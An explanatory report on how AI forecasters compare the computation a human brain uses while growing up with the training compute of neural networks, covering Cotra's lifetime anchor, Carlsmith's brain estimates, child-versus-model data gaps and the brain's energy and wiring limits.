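# Brains and gradient-trained networks as compute-efficient learners

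## What the efficiency multiplier is and how the first estimate was made

The human brain and the artificial neural networks behind modern AI both learn by changing the strengths of a very large number of connections. AI forecasters have long used the brain as a reference point because it is the one system known to reach human-level ability and because they can estimate, very roughly, how much computation it does. To estimate how much computation it takes to train a machine, they also need a conversion factor, the *efficiency multiplier*, which is how much more or less computation the machine needs than a brain to learn as much as a person learns while growing up. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), proposed its best-known early value in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020).

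### Neurons, parameters and training

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it meets other neurons. A spike that reaches a synapse can release chemicals that push the receiving neuron towards or away from firing. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of that push in a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the recent activity of the neurons on both sides of the synapse, and much of learning consists of these changes. The human brain has around 100 billion neurons and around 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses.

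An artificial neural network is far simpler than a brain. It consists of layers of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. People often compare a parameter with a synapse because both set how strongly one unit affects another, although a synapse is also living tissue with its own chemistry.

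The parameters start out random, and training gives them useful values. In Karnofsky's example in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a network learning to tell dogs from cats receives a million labelled photographs, and after each one its wiring shifts a little towards the right answer for similar cases. This is usually done by gradient descent. A formula turns the network's mistakes into one number, the loss. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. The training program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with new examples. It computes the gradient by backpropagation, which runs the network forward to get an answer and then passes the error backward through the layers. For a language model, the examples are pieces of text called tokens, each about three quarters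 of an English word, and the task is to predict the next one.

### What training costs

This report measures computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second, and confusing this rate with a total can ruin an estimate. Large totals are written in shorthand, so 1e15 means a 1 followed by 15 zeros.

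A simple rule connects the size of a network to the cost of training it:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute, which adds 4 FLOP, because, as *CWM* (2025) explains, it requires gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs of each layer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, applied the same count to real training runs, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses the factor of 6 in its compute estimates.

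The European Commission's guidelines on AI models apply the rule to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports. Multiplying the two numbers together and then by 6 gives 7.5e22 FLOP, the Commission's figure.

The rule assumes a dense network, which uses every parameter on every token. In a sparse network, only the active parameters count. The rule also leaves out attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to earlier ones. This makes little difference when the model is wide compared with the length of text it handles at once. Attention was typically less than 10% of the total compute for the models in the GPT-3 paper, but it can be too large to ignore with very long texts.

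### The multiplier and its sign

The efficiency multiplier is a ratio of two totals:

efficiency multiplier = training FLOP a machine needs for human-level ability ÷ FLOP a brain performs from birth to adulthood

The candidate values span many factors of ten, so their logarithms are easier to work with. An adjustment of +3 orders of magnitude means the machine needs 1,000 times as much computation as the brain. An adjustment of 0 means the two need the same amount, and −1 means the machine needs a tenth as much as the brain. Any positive adjustment means the brain is the more efficient learner.

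Both quantities are totals over the whole of learning, so the multiplier depends on both the amount of data and the compute used to process each piece of it. A machine could read a thousand times as many words as a person and still use the same total compute, if it used a thousandth as much per word as a brain does.

### The brain's computation per second

For the denominator, Cotra relied on Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks. The approach he trusted most works upward from the brain's parts. His shorter account, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, gives the arithmetic. The brain has 1e14 to 1e15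 synapses, and each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. A simple model of how one spike arriving at a synapse affects the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP. Allowing up to 100 FLOP, in case the process is more complicated, gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

Processes inside neurons could in principle add a great deal of computation. But the brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, and allowing 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron gives a total in the same range. Carlsmith also expected the brain's learning processes to fit within that range, though he considered them a significant source of uncertainty.

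His central figure is 1e15 FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that this would be enough, given the right software, and put less than a 10% chance on the task needing more than 1e21. Estimates from other methods vary more widely. Scaling up from models of the retina, for example, gives anything from 1e12 to 1e20, depending on the model.

The 1e15 FLOP/s figure is a compute budget that would probably be enough to match the brain, not a measurement of the brain itself. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows that so many bricks are enough but not how few would do. The multiplier has this uncertain figure in its denominator, so it means little unless the brain estimate is given with it. Suppose a machine reached human-level ability after 1e27 FLOP of training. The adjustment would be +3 with a brain at 1e15 FLOP/s and +5 with a brain at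 1e13 FLOP/s.

### The lifetime anchor

Cotra tried to forecast transformative AI, which she defined as software that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a conversation with Filan (2021), she specified this as economic growth ten times faster than today's, and said that a model with that effect could be somewhat less capable overall than a human. Her estimates are therefore for a slightly easier target than full human-level ability.

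She considered six hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. Three start from a network of roughly the brain's size and use existing models to extrapolate how much computation its training would take. One starts from the information in the human genome, and another from the computation of all animal brains over evolution. The sixth, the lifetime anchor, is that training takes about as much computation as a brain performs during one human upbringing, after an adjustment. Only the lifetime anchor uses the efficiency multiplier directly.

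The anchor itself takes one line. A person needs about 1 billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from infancy to peak productivity, and

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP.

The choice of age hardly matters, since stopping at 20 would lower the total by only 0.2 orders of magnitude. There is more disagreement about whether a lifetime is the right period. In the discussion under *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers*, one side holds that evolution trained the brain. The other side compares training a model to learning within one life and, like Cotra, multiplies Carlsmith's figure by a billion seconds.

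An estimate of 1e24 FLOP seemed strikingly small in 2020, because AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, had already used about 1e23. Cotra did not believe that 2020 methods were within a factor of ten of transformative AI, so she raised the estimate by multiplying her distribution for the brain's lifetime computation by a second distribution, which represents the efficiency multiplier. The second distribution has a median of +3 orders of magnitude, a standard deviation of about 5, and a skew to the right, so high values trail off more slowly than low ones. This raised the median for training computation to 1e27 FLOP.

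Cotra's +3 is the median of a very wide guess, with a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude. Without the skew, one standard deviation either side of the median would run from a machine that needs a hundredth of the brain's computation to one that needs 100 million times as much. The guess was also conditional on the lifetime anchor being the right one to use.

Cotra then adjusted the distribution to reflect that no one had yet built transformative AI. If 1e23 FLOP had been enough, some company would presumably have built it already, since AlphaStar's training cost only about $1 million. So she set the probability of anything below 1e23 FLOP to roughly zero, left values above 1e27 alone, and scaled the probabilities in between. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and raised its median to 1e28 FLOP.

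Reading the final figure as a multiplier of +4 would be a mistake for most purposes, because the extra order of magnitude reflects what AI companies had failed to build by 2020. Someone who sets a multiplier from facts about learning, and later checks it against the record of trained models, would count the same evidence twice by starting from +4.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of about 5%, as Epoch AI also reports in its guide to the forecast. She again counted the missing products against the hypothesis. She describes that as almost a factor of two, although losing 30% of a distribution is closer to a factor of 1.4. Her other main reason was that models consistently needed many more examples than people to learn a comparable task. She could see two ways for the hypothesis to come true, but thought both unlikely. Either a network much smaller than the brain would suffice and could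 learn from feedback that arrives within seconds, or researchers would find a way to train a brain-sized network on far less data than the trends implied. The most-quoted value of the multiplier therefore comes from the part of the forecast that Cotra trusted least, and it had little influence on her headline date of around 2050. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that date is no longer plausible.

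### Why three orders of magnitude

Cotra gave four reasons for shifting the lifetime anchor by more than one order of magnitude. They differ a good deal in strength.

*Models already used many lifetimes of data.* GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a human about 100 billion seconds, or 100 lifetimes, to read. By a similar count, AlphaStar had 10,000 lifetimes of experience, and OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, had 200. None of these systems was close to transformative, and Cotra did not expect larger ones to need much less data.

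This is her most concrete evidence, but it is evidence about data, and the multiplier is about computation. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so the rule of 6 puts its training at about 3e23 FLOP, which is less than a third of one human lifetime on Carlsmith's central figure. It read a hundred times more than any person could and still did less computing, because each token cost it so little. (It also learned much less than a person does, so the comparison doesn't yield a multiplier by itself.)

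A larger network needs more computation to process each token, and it also needs more training tokens, because the amount of data required grows with the number of parameters. In Cotra's extrapolations, data grows as roughly the 0.8 power of the parameter count, so ten times the parameters means about 6 times the data and about 60 times the training computation, or nearly two orders of magnitude. She already expected a transformative model to need one order of magnitude more computation to run than a brain, which on this reasoning implies about two orders of magnitude more for training.

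The reasoning is sound for networks that follow those trends, but it is an odd fit for the lifetime anchor, which, as Cotra points out, makes no direct assumption about the size of the model. The argument also overlaps with the one from data, since both rest on the observation that networks need a lot of examples. Adding the two together would count the same examples twice.

*Artefacts are especially expensive to make.* Cotra drew on a brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts, in which the human devices typically used 1 to 3 orders of magnitude more energy to run and 3 to 5 orders of magnitude more to manufacture. In her interview with Filan, she gave the example of solar panels, which turn sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves do but are far more expensive to produce. Cotra compared the brain's FLOP/s to the energy a device uses while it runs, and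 the computation of a whole upbringing to the energy needed to build the device. By this analogy, the gap between artificial networks and brains should be larger for training than for running.

This is the only one of the four that points directly to a number near 3, and it rests on an analogy. Solar panels are expensive because of the materials processing they require, which living cells do very well. It is not obvious that the same ratio should hold for learning, which requires arithmetic and no manufacturing.

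Evolution may have equipped newborns with priors, which are expectations a learner has before seeing any data, such as a sense of what faces look like, how language is structured, or how objects behave. Cotra allowed that researchers might find it fairly easy to give a network the same priors. Even then, they might need some trial and error to work out how, or the network might have to spend part of its training catching up. She treated the catching up as a fixed amount of extra learning at the start. This would produce a large multiplier only if it were large compared with everything the child learns afterwards, and Cotra did not try to estimate it.

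She did not add these considerations up, and it is hard to see how one could. She says she chose 3 "somewhat arbitrarily". Most of the considerations favour a positive adjustment, and accepting them makes +1 look low, but they would fit +2 or +5 about as well as +3.

### The separate adjustment for running a model

The same forecast includes an adjustment of +1 that is easy to confuse with the +3, but it applies to running a model that has already been trained. Cotra estimated that a transformative model would use about 1e16 FLOP for each second's worth of human experience it handles, compared with 1e15 for the brain. She told Filan that the model might save one order of magnitude because it would not need every ability a brain has, but that human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than nature's, for a net increase of one order of magnitude.

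The hypotheses that start from the size of a network use this figure to estimate parameters and data. Those that start from a brain-sized network have medians from 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP. The lifetime anchor estimates total training computation directly, without using model size, so it would be an error to add the +1 to the +3 or to treat the +1 as an efficiency multiplier. When Karnofsky writes that the forecast assumes a model about ten times the size of a human brain, he is describing the computation needed to run the model.

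### Two intuitions about the sign

All four of Cotra's reasons support a multiplier above 1, but there is also a case for one below 1. *Biological Anchors*, a review of her forecast, says that human designers might do better than the blind chance of evolution, or might do worse because much of biology is still far beyond human technology.

A brain must fit inside a skull, run on the energy in food, grow from a single cell according to a compact genome, and work with slow, unreliable parts. It also evolved through changes to earlier designs, with no chance to start over. Carlsmith lists constraints like these among the reasons why a computer might match the brain with less than 1e13 FLOP/s. He was discussing the compute needed to run a brain, but the same reasoning applies to learning. Engineers who face few of these limits might find a learning procedure that gets more out of each operation.

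The first argument that brains learn with less compute than neural networks is that evolution has shaped nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years, while engineers have worked on neural networks for only a few decades. The 1e24 FLOP figure leaves out the evolutionary search because the count starts at birth. If evolution gave newborns a very good learning procedure or a good deal of knowledge, a network that starts from random parameters needs more training compute to make up the difference, and the adjustment is positive.

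## Turning the gap in training data into a gap in computation

People learn to talk, read and drive from far less data than neural networks need for comparable skills. This is evidence that the brain has higher *sample efficiency*, meaning that it needs less data to reach a given level of performance. The efficiency multiplier measures *compute efficiency*, or how little computation a learner needs to reach that level. Needing less data doesn't imply needing less computation, because a learner can use far more data than a person and still do less computing, as GPT-3 did.

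### How large the gap in words is

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million words between birth and adulthood. Leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and Patel puts the difference at close to a factor of a million. For a model near the bottom of that range, with 30 trillion tokens, the factor is 150,000. (This treats a word and a token as the same thing. Converting the tokens into words first would lower it to about 110,000, which hardly matters at this level of precision.)

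*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives upper and lower bounds on how many words a person hears or reads while growing up. The people around a child produce at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by age 5 and about 200 million by age 20. A keen reader adds perhaps 10 million a year, so a literate 20-year-old might reach 400 million. Children in homes with little talk hear about a tenth as much, or 6 million words by age 5 and 30 million by age 20. These children can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

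Frank found a data gap of four or five orders of magnitude between the models of 2023 and children, and of at least three between those models and the most literate adults. Most of those models had trained on a few trillion tokens or fewer. Training sets have since grown to 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 and 36 trillion for Qwen 3. With 30 trillion tokens, Frank's bounds for a 20-year-old give a gap of about five to six orders of magnitude.

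Some of the data gap may come from how researchers test the two learners. Frank notes that language models usually face complex reasoning tasks, while children get simple ones with plenty of help. He doubts that fairer tests would close the gap, because adults pass most of the tests given to language models despite having seen only a tiny fraction as much text.

### What models learn from a childhood's worth of words

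Researchers have tried training networks on about as many words as a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words in its main track, roughly what a child has heard by age 12 or 13, and to 10 million in a smaller track. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth edition, which added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. Entrants may go through the text ten times, but as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, the rules don't limit FLOP.

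The models learn a lot of grammar. BLiMP, one of the contest's tests, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a single grammatical point, and a model scores when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The best entries in the first contest came close to human scores, which *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) attributes to genuine grammatical generalisation. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries in the third contest were comparable to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

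Models trained on 100 million words learn much less about the world than about grammar. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) gives results for four such models trained under the 2026 rules. Their best scores were 78% on BLiMP, a grammar test, and 55% on EWoK, a test of everyday world knowledge. Guessing gives 50% on both. On a test of tracking objects as they move between boxes, the best model scored 22%, against 20% for guessing. Other 2026 entrants did a little better on world knowledge. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a score of 59.5%, the highest on a leaderboard of 55 entries when the paper was written.

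The models also cannot take on a new task from an explanation or a few examples, the ability Frank illustrates with the board game. The organisers of the third contest looked into replacing some of their tests, which require extra training, with plain prompts, but concluded that 100 million words were too few for robust learning from a prompt. They cite work by Olsson and colleagues, who found that the circuits behind this ability form only after a network has been trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Even the lower figure is about ten times the number of words a person encounters by adulthood.

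So a person learns far more than a network from the same amount of data, but the person's brain also does far more computation on that data. One of the stronger baselines in the third contest had about 120 million parameters and trained for 12,330 steps of 131,072 tokens, or 1.6 billion tokens. By the rule of 6, that took about 1.2e18 FLOP, which a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s does in 20 minutes. To use as much computation as a brain does in 18 years on the same ten passes through the text, a network would need about 60 trillion parameters. BabyLM therefore shows how much a network can learn from a child's supply of words with very little computation, but not how much it could learn with as much computation as a brain uses.

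Within the contest's narrow range, the evidence on whether more computation helps is mixed. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that entries with more training FLOP tended to score higher. The organisers then capped the number of passes through the text, partly because dozens of passes favoured teams with more hardware. After that change, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between training FLOP and scores in the text-only tracks. New training objectives and network designs made more difference.

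*Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) improved on its baseline by 11 points and ranked first in the multilingual track at the time of submission. It used a larger model, fed it single characters instead of word pieces, and had a large language model summarise and translate the training text. The result needs caution because that language model had been trained on far more than 100 million words, so some of that text reached the submitted model indirectly.

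### Converting words into FLOP

To compare the cost of the two learners, take a brain at Carlsmith's central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s. Eighteen years is about 5.7e8 seconds, so the brain performs

1e15 FLOP/s × 5.7e8 seconds ≈ 6e23 FLOP.

For the machine, take an illustrative language model with 1 trillion active parameters (1e12) and 30 trillion training tokens (3e13). Its training costs

6 × 1e12 × 3e13 = 1.8e26 FLOP.

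The model trains on 150,000 times as many words as the person encounters, but it uses only about 300 times as much computation.

The difference comes from the amount of processing per word. The model performs 6e12 FLOP for each token. The person encounters one word every 2.8 seconds on average, counting sleep and silence. In that time, a brain at 1e15 FLOP/s performs 2.8e15 FLOP, nearly 500 times as much as the model performs per token. Most of the brain's computation goes to seeing, moving and other functions besides language, but the multiplier's denominator includes all of it.

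Written out in full, the ratio is

computation ratio = (6 × parameters × tokens) ÷ (brain FLOP/s × seconds of life).

The computation ratio does not depend on how many words the person heard. It is the same for a 20-year-old who grew up with 30 million words and one who grew up with 400 million, though their data gaps differ by more than a factor of ten. The model's parameter count strongly affects the computation ratio but doesn't change the data gap. A model with 10 billion active parameters instead of a trillion could train on the same 30 trillion tokens with about 3 times the brain's computation.

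The brain's speed matters just as much, and Carlsmith estimates it at 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* that Carlsmith was too cautious about how many spikes reach synapses each second. Byrnes treats 1e14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound on what human-level AI would need. The table gives the computation ratio for the same illustrative model at each speed.

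| Brain's speed (FLOP/s) | Brain's computation by age 18 (FLOP) | Model's computation ÷ brain's | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 6e21 | about 30,000 | +4.5 |
| 1e14 | 6e22 | about 3,000 | +3.5 |
| 1e15 | 6e23 | about 300 | +2.5 |
| 1e17 | 6e25 | about 3 | +0.5 |

With the highest figure the brain has almost no advantage left, although the gap in words is still a factor of 150,000.

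These ratios are not yet efficiency multipliers, because they compare the resources used by two learners that end up with different abilities. A large language model can write in dozens of languages and has learned from more text than any person could read. An 18-year-old can cook a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen and learn a new job by watching someone do it. Which of them has learned more depends on the test. Language models had overtaken people at predicting the next token by 2022, but no machine has yet been trained to run a household for a week.

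A model with deliberately limited knowledge makes the comparison a little closer. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) filtered a large collection of educational web pages down to what American schools teach up to the fifth grade, when children are about 11. This left 88 billion tokens, which is still about 500 times the number of words that a child of 11 has heard by Frank's upper estimate. Even with that much more text, one pass through it with their largest model, which has 5 billion parameters, takes about 2.6e21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the roughly 3.5e23 FLOP that a brain at 1e15 FLOP/s performs in 11 years. The model does not match an 11-year-old, because the filter limits what it can know to the school curriculum but doesn't give it a child's other abilities.

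### Counting what children see

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for 12 years, has argued that the data gap reverses once vision is included. His 2024 estimate starts from the optic nerves, which have about 2 million fibres between them. He assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second and that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in the first four years:

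2e6 fibres × 10 bytes per second × 5.8e7 seconds ≈ 1.15e15 bytes.

LeCun originally estimated that a four-year-old had received 1,150 terabytes of visual data, more than 50 times the 20 terabytes of text used to train a language model (10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each). By 2026 he was making a milder claim. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he now says that a four-year-old has taken in about 1e14 bytes through vision, roughly as much as all the text on the internet. His original calculation gives about that figure if each optic nerve fibre carries 1 byte a second instead of 10.

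Measurements favour the lower rate. In 2006, Koch and colleagues recorded from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through roughly a million fibres. That is 10 bits a second per fibre, compared with 80 in LeCun's first version. The two eyes also see largely the same scene, so the second eye adds perhaps 20% more information rather than doubling it. With both corrections, vision supplies about 1.2e7 bits a second. A 12-year-old has been awake for about 2e8 seconds and so has received about 2.4e15 bits, or 300 terabytes. LeCun's first assumptions would give about 4,000 terabytes for the same period.

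A training set of 40 trillion tokens takes up about 80 terabytes at 2 bytes per token, so the child has received about 4 times as much data. If we count only the information in the text, at about 4 bits per token, the factor rises to 15. This second comparison favors the child because it corrects for repetition in the text but not in vision. Most of what the eye sends is repetition (a child looking at a wall for a minute learns little after the first second), and nobody has measured how much information remains over long periods once it is removed.

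Patel gets a much smaller number by estimating that a person's sensory experience amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, or between a few dozen and about a thousand per waking second. If the true figure is 100 billion, the model trained on 30 trillion tokens has still had 300 times as much data as the person. Whether people or models receive more data therefore depends on how heavily one compresses the signal from the eye, and there is no agreed way to do that.

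Blind people are the best evidence that the volume of raw sensory data doesn't explain human ability. By one rough estimate, vision supplies over 99% of the data that reaches the brain. Yet people who are blind from birth are just as intelligent as everyone else, apart from tasks that depend directly on sight, and much the same is true of people who are both deaf and blind. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

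This objection is strong against counting bytes, but weaker against the idea that physical experience helps in some other way. A blind child still handles objects, moves around and finds out what happens when a cup falls, and these experiences may teach a lot in very few bits. Frank lists such grounding in the senses as one possible reason why children need so few words, along with conversation aimed at the child and whatever evolution supplied. The BabyLM contests have tested the grounding idea only weakly. In the third contest, the baselines trained on captioned pictures scored about 55 on the language tasks, while the better text-only baselines scored 60 to 63 with the same limit on words. But the contest received only one picture-based entry, and the organisers suspect that the ready-made image data they supplied held the picture-trained models back.

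The dispute about sensory data matters less for the computation ratio than it seems to. The brain's 6e23 FLOP already includes processing everything the person saw, heard and touched, so adding 300 terabytes of vision to the child's data changes the data gap but not the brain's computation. However, if a machine needs a comparable amount of video to reach human-level ability, its training will take more computation than a count of text tokens suggests. Many leading models train on images as well as text, and a fair comparison with sighted people would have to count those images too.

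### The learner driver

Driving is the most popular example of the data gap, and the one the two sides have debated in most detail. Patel says a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and others say 30. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 600 to 900 miles. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with the company's supervised self-driving software. That is at least 200,000 times the teenager's mileage for Waymo and more than 10 million times for Tesla.

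These figures only roughly indicate how much data the systems needed. Cars keep adding miles after they already drive well, and the companies do not train on every mile. They also train on simulated driving, which for Waymo amounts to billions of miles.

By 16, the teenager has already spent years learning to judge distances, follow moving objects, predict what other people will do and control a body. The 20 hours of driving lessons build on these skills. A brain at 1e15 FLOP/s performs about 7e19 FLOP in 20 hours and about 5e23 in 16 years, which is 7,000 times as much. Comparing only the lessons with everything a self-driving network learned from a random start would therefore leave out nearly all of the human's training.

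Patel accepts the point but says the gap is still at least three to four orders of magnitude, even counting those 16 years. That seems right for Tesla and high for Waymo. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's 10 billion miles took about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times as long, while Waymo's 200 million road miles took only 70 times as long. Including Waymo's simulated miles would raise its ratio to nearly a thousand or more. These ratios count every waking hour of childhood as driving practice, which is the assumption most favorable to the machines.

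Another explanation for the data gap in driving is that the network has to run on a computer in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has over a thousand times as many synapses as that network would have parameters. Smaller networks generally need more data to reach the same performance, so a company that cannot enlarge its network has to collect more driving data. On this view, limited hardware causes much of the gap, which would shrink if cars carried bigger computers. This is a reasonable explanation for driving, but it does not apply to language models, which run in data centres and still need trillions of tokens. A laboratory could also test a much larger driving network on a computer too big for a car.

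Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a person's 30 hours of driving lessons with a fleet's mileage. He proposes instead giving any general learning algorithm that people know how to write today the equivalent of an 18-year childhood, spent exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. He is confident that no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would have done this already, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. He rejects the suggestions that such a system exists in principle and is merely too big for a car or too expensive to train.

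A defender of current methods, replying to Byrnes online, thought it about 60% likely that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. EfficientZero V2 is a program that learns Atari games by building a model of the game and planning inside it. The enlarged version would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current computer. The defender conceded that a few ideas are still missing for human-like learning, but expected them to require more computation.

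Nobody has run either experiment, so the disagreement is about how much we can infer from that. Byrnes's inference is fairly strong if the test would be cheap, since the reward for passing it is enormous. It is much weaker if the test needs a network a thousand times larger than any a carmaker could put in a car, because then the companies had a good commercial reason to collect driving data instead.

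Byrnes compares learners given the same amount of experience, whereas the efficiency multiplier counts only FLOP and puts no limit on the machine's data. He could therefore be right even if the brain doesn't learn with less computation. An algorithm that fails after 18 years of experience might succeed after 1,800, and if it used little enough computation per hour of experience, its whole training could still take fewer FLOP than the teenager's.

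## Deciding which limits of the brain's hardware count

A brain learns on about 20 watts of power, with slow and unreliable parts, inside a skull that has to fit through a birth canal. These limits could have made it either more or less compute-efficient.

A limit of the brain's hardware counts only if it changes the number of operations a learner needs. The efficiency multiplier measures only FLOP, so the energy, time or space each operation takes doesn't affect it. If a chip uses 50 times as much energy per operation as a brain, training takes more energy but the same number of operations. But if noise forces a brain to repeat a calculation ten times, the repeats add to the brain's total, and a machine that doesn't need them has a lower multiplier.

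### Energy, wiring and precision

The brain's 20 watts cover everything from perception and memory to movement, as Wang (2026) notes in *How does the brain do more with less energy?* Over 18 years, that adds up to about 1.1e10 joules, or 3,200 kilowatt-hours. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) put the energy a brain uses to learn over a lifetime orders of magnitude below what AI systems use.

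Only part of that gap belongs in the multiplier. The illustrative language model trains with 1.8e26 FLOP. On chips that perform 1e12 operations per joule, a round figure for recent AI hardware, its training uses 1.8e14 joules, about 16,000 times as much as the brain. If the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s, the model's larger number of operations accounts for a factor of about 300, and its higher energy use per operation accounts for the other factor of 50. Counting the whole energy gap would therefore overstate the multiplier by 1.7 orders of magnitude.

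Comparisons with supercomputers mislead in the same way. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, point out that the brain uses less than a millionth of the power of the largest supercomputer. But Frontier, the fastest in 2023, performs 1.7e18 FLOP/s on its 21 megawatts, as much as 1,700 brains on Carlsmith's central figure. On that figure, the brain uses about 1/600 as much energy per operation as Frontier.

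Energy use could still determine whether a machine is worth running. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) argues that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future because its computations would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. Byrnes counters this kind of argument by calculating that a machine needing 1,000 times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, or a little more with cooling, which is less than the minimum wage where he lives.

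Wiring also affects only the resources needed to run a computation, not its FLOP count, which leaves out the movement of data. The long fibres that connect distant regions make up about half of the human brain, according to *Making BREAD*. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) cites an estimate that fetching two numbers from a chip's memory can take 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), a long essay on the brain's physical limits, Jacob Cannell calculates that a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training, would need about 300 kilowatts just to read all the weights of a brain-sized network from memory 100 times a second. The brain has a large advantage here because it stores each weight in the synapse that uses it and sends only the neurons' outputs over long distances.

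Precision makes little difference either. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how precisely a synapse stores its strength by examining rat brain tissue under an electron microscope. They looked for places where one nerve fibre made two or more synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Such synapses have received the same signals, so any difference in their size indicates imprecision. Cannell cites this work for a figure of about 5 bits per synapse, enough for 32 distinct strengths. Other research suggests that artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per parameter to learn. The two learners are therefore roughly equal in precision, and a low-precision operation counts as one FLOP for both.

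### Cannell's case that the brain is near the physical limits

According to *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Cannell's larger claim is that the brain is close to the best possible trade-off between size, speed, heat and energy for a practical 10-watt computer.

Cannell's argument starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information, which is about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature (an electronvolt is 1.6e-19 joules). He argues that a bit needs about 1 electronvolt to be reliable, and that a signal uses about another electronvolt for every nanometre of wire it crosses. Moving a bit one millimetre would then take roughly 100 femtojoules (1e-13 joules), which is close to what real chips use, and the brain's wiring would need about 1 watt in total. He adds 0.1 to 1 watt for the synapses, assuming that the more precise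 ones each need about 100,000 charge carriers to perform a multiplication. He puts the brain's actual power at 10 watts, which would be within about a factor of ten of his estimated minimum.

He thinks heat also explains the brain's size and slowness. Without active cooling, a brain a tenth as wide that used the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin. A brain that ran at a computer's clock speed would draw about 10 megawatts.

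In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil (2023) disputed Cannell's physics, arguing that a computer could in principle recover most of the energy in a bit, however reliable the bit is, and that moving information requires no minimum amount of energy. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data without using any. On this view, the limit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers is less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's analysis. Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which lose the energy in every bit, and that almost nobody is working on computers that recover it.

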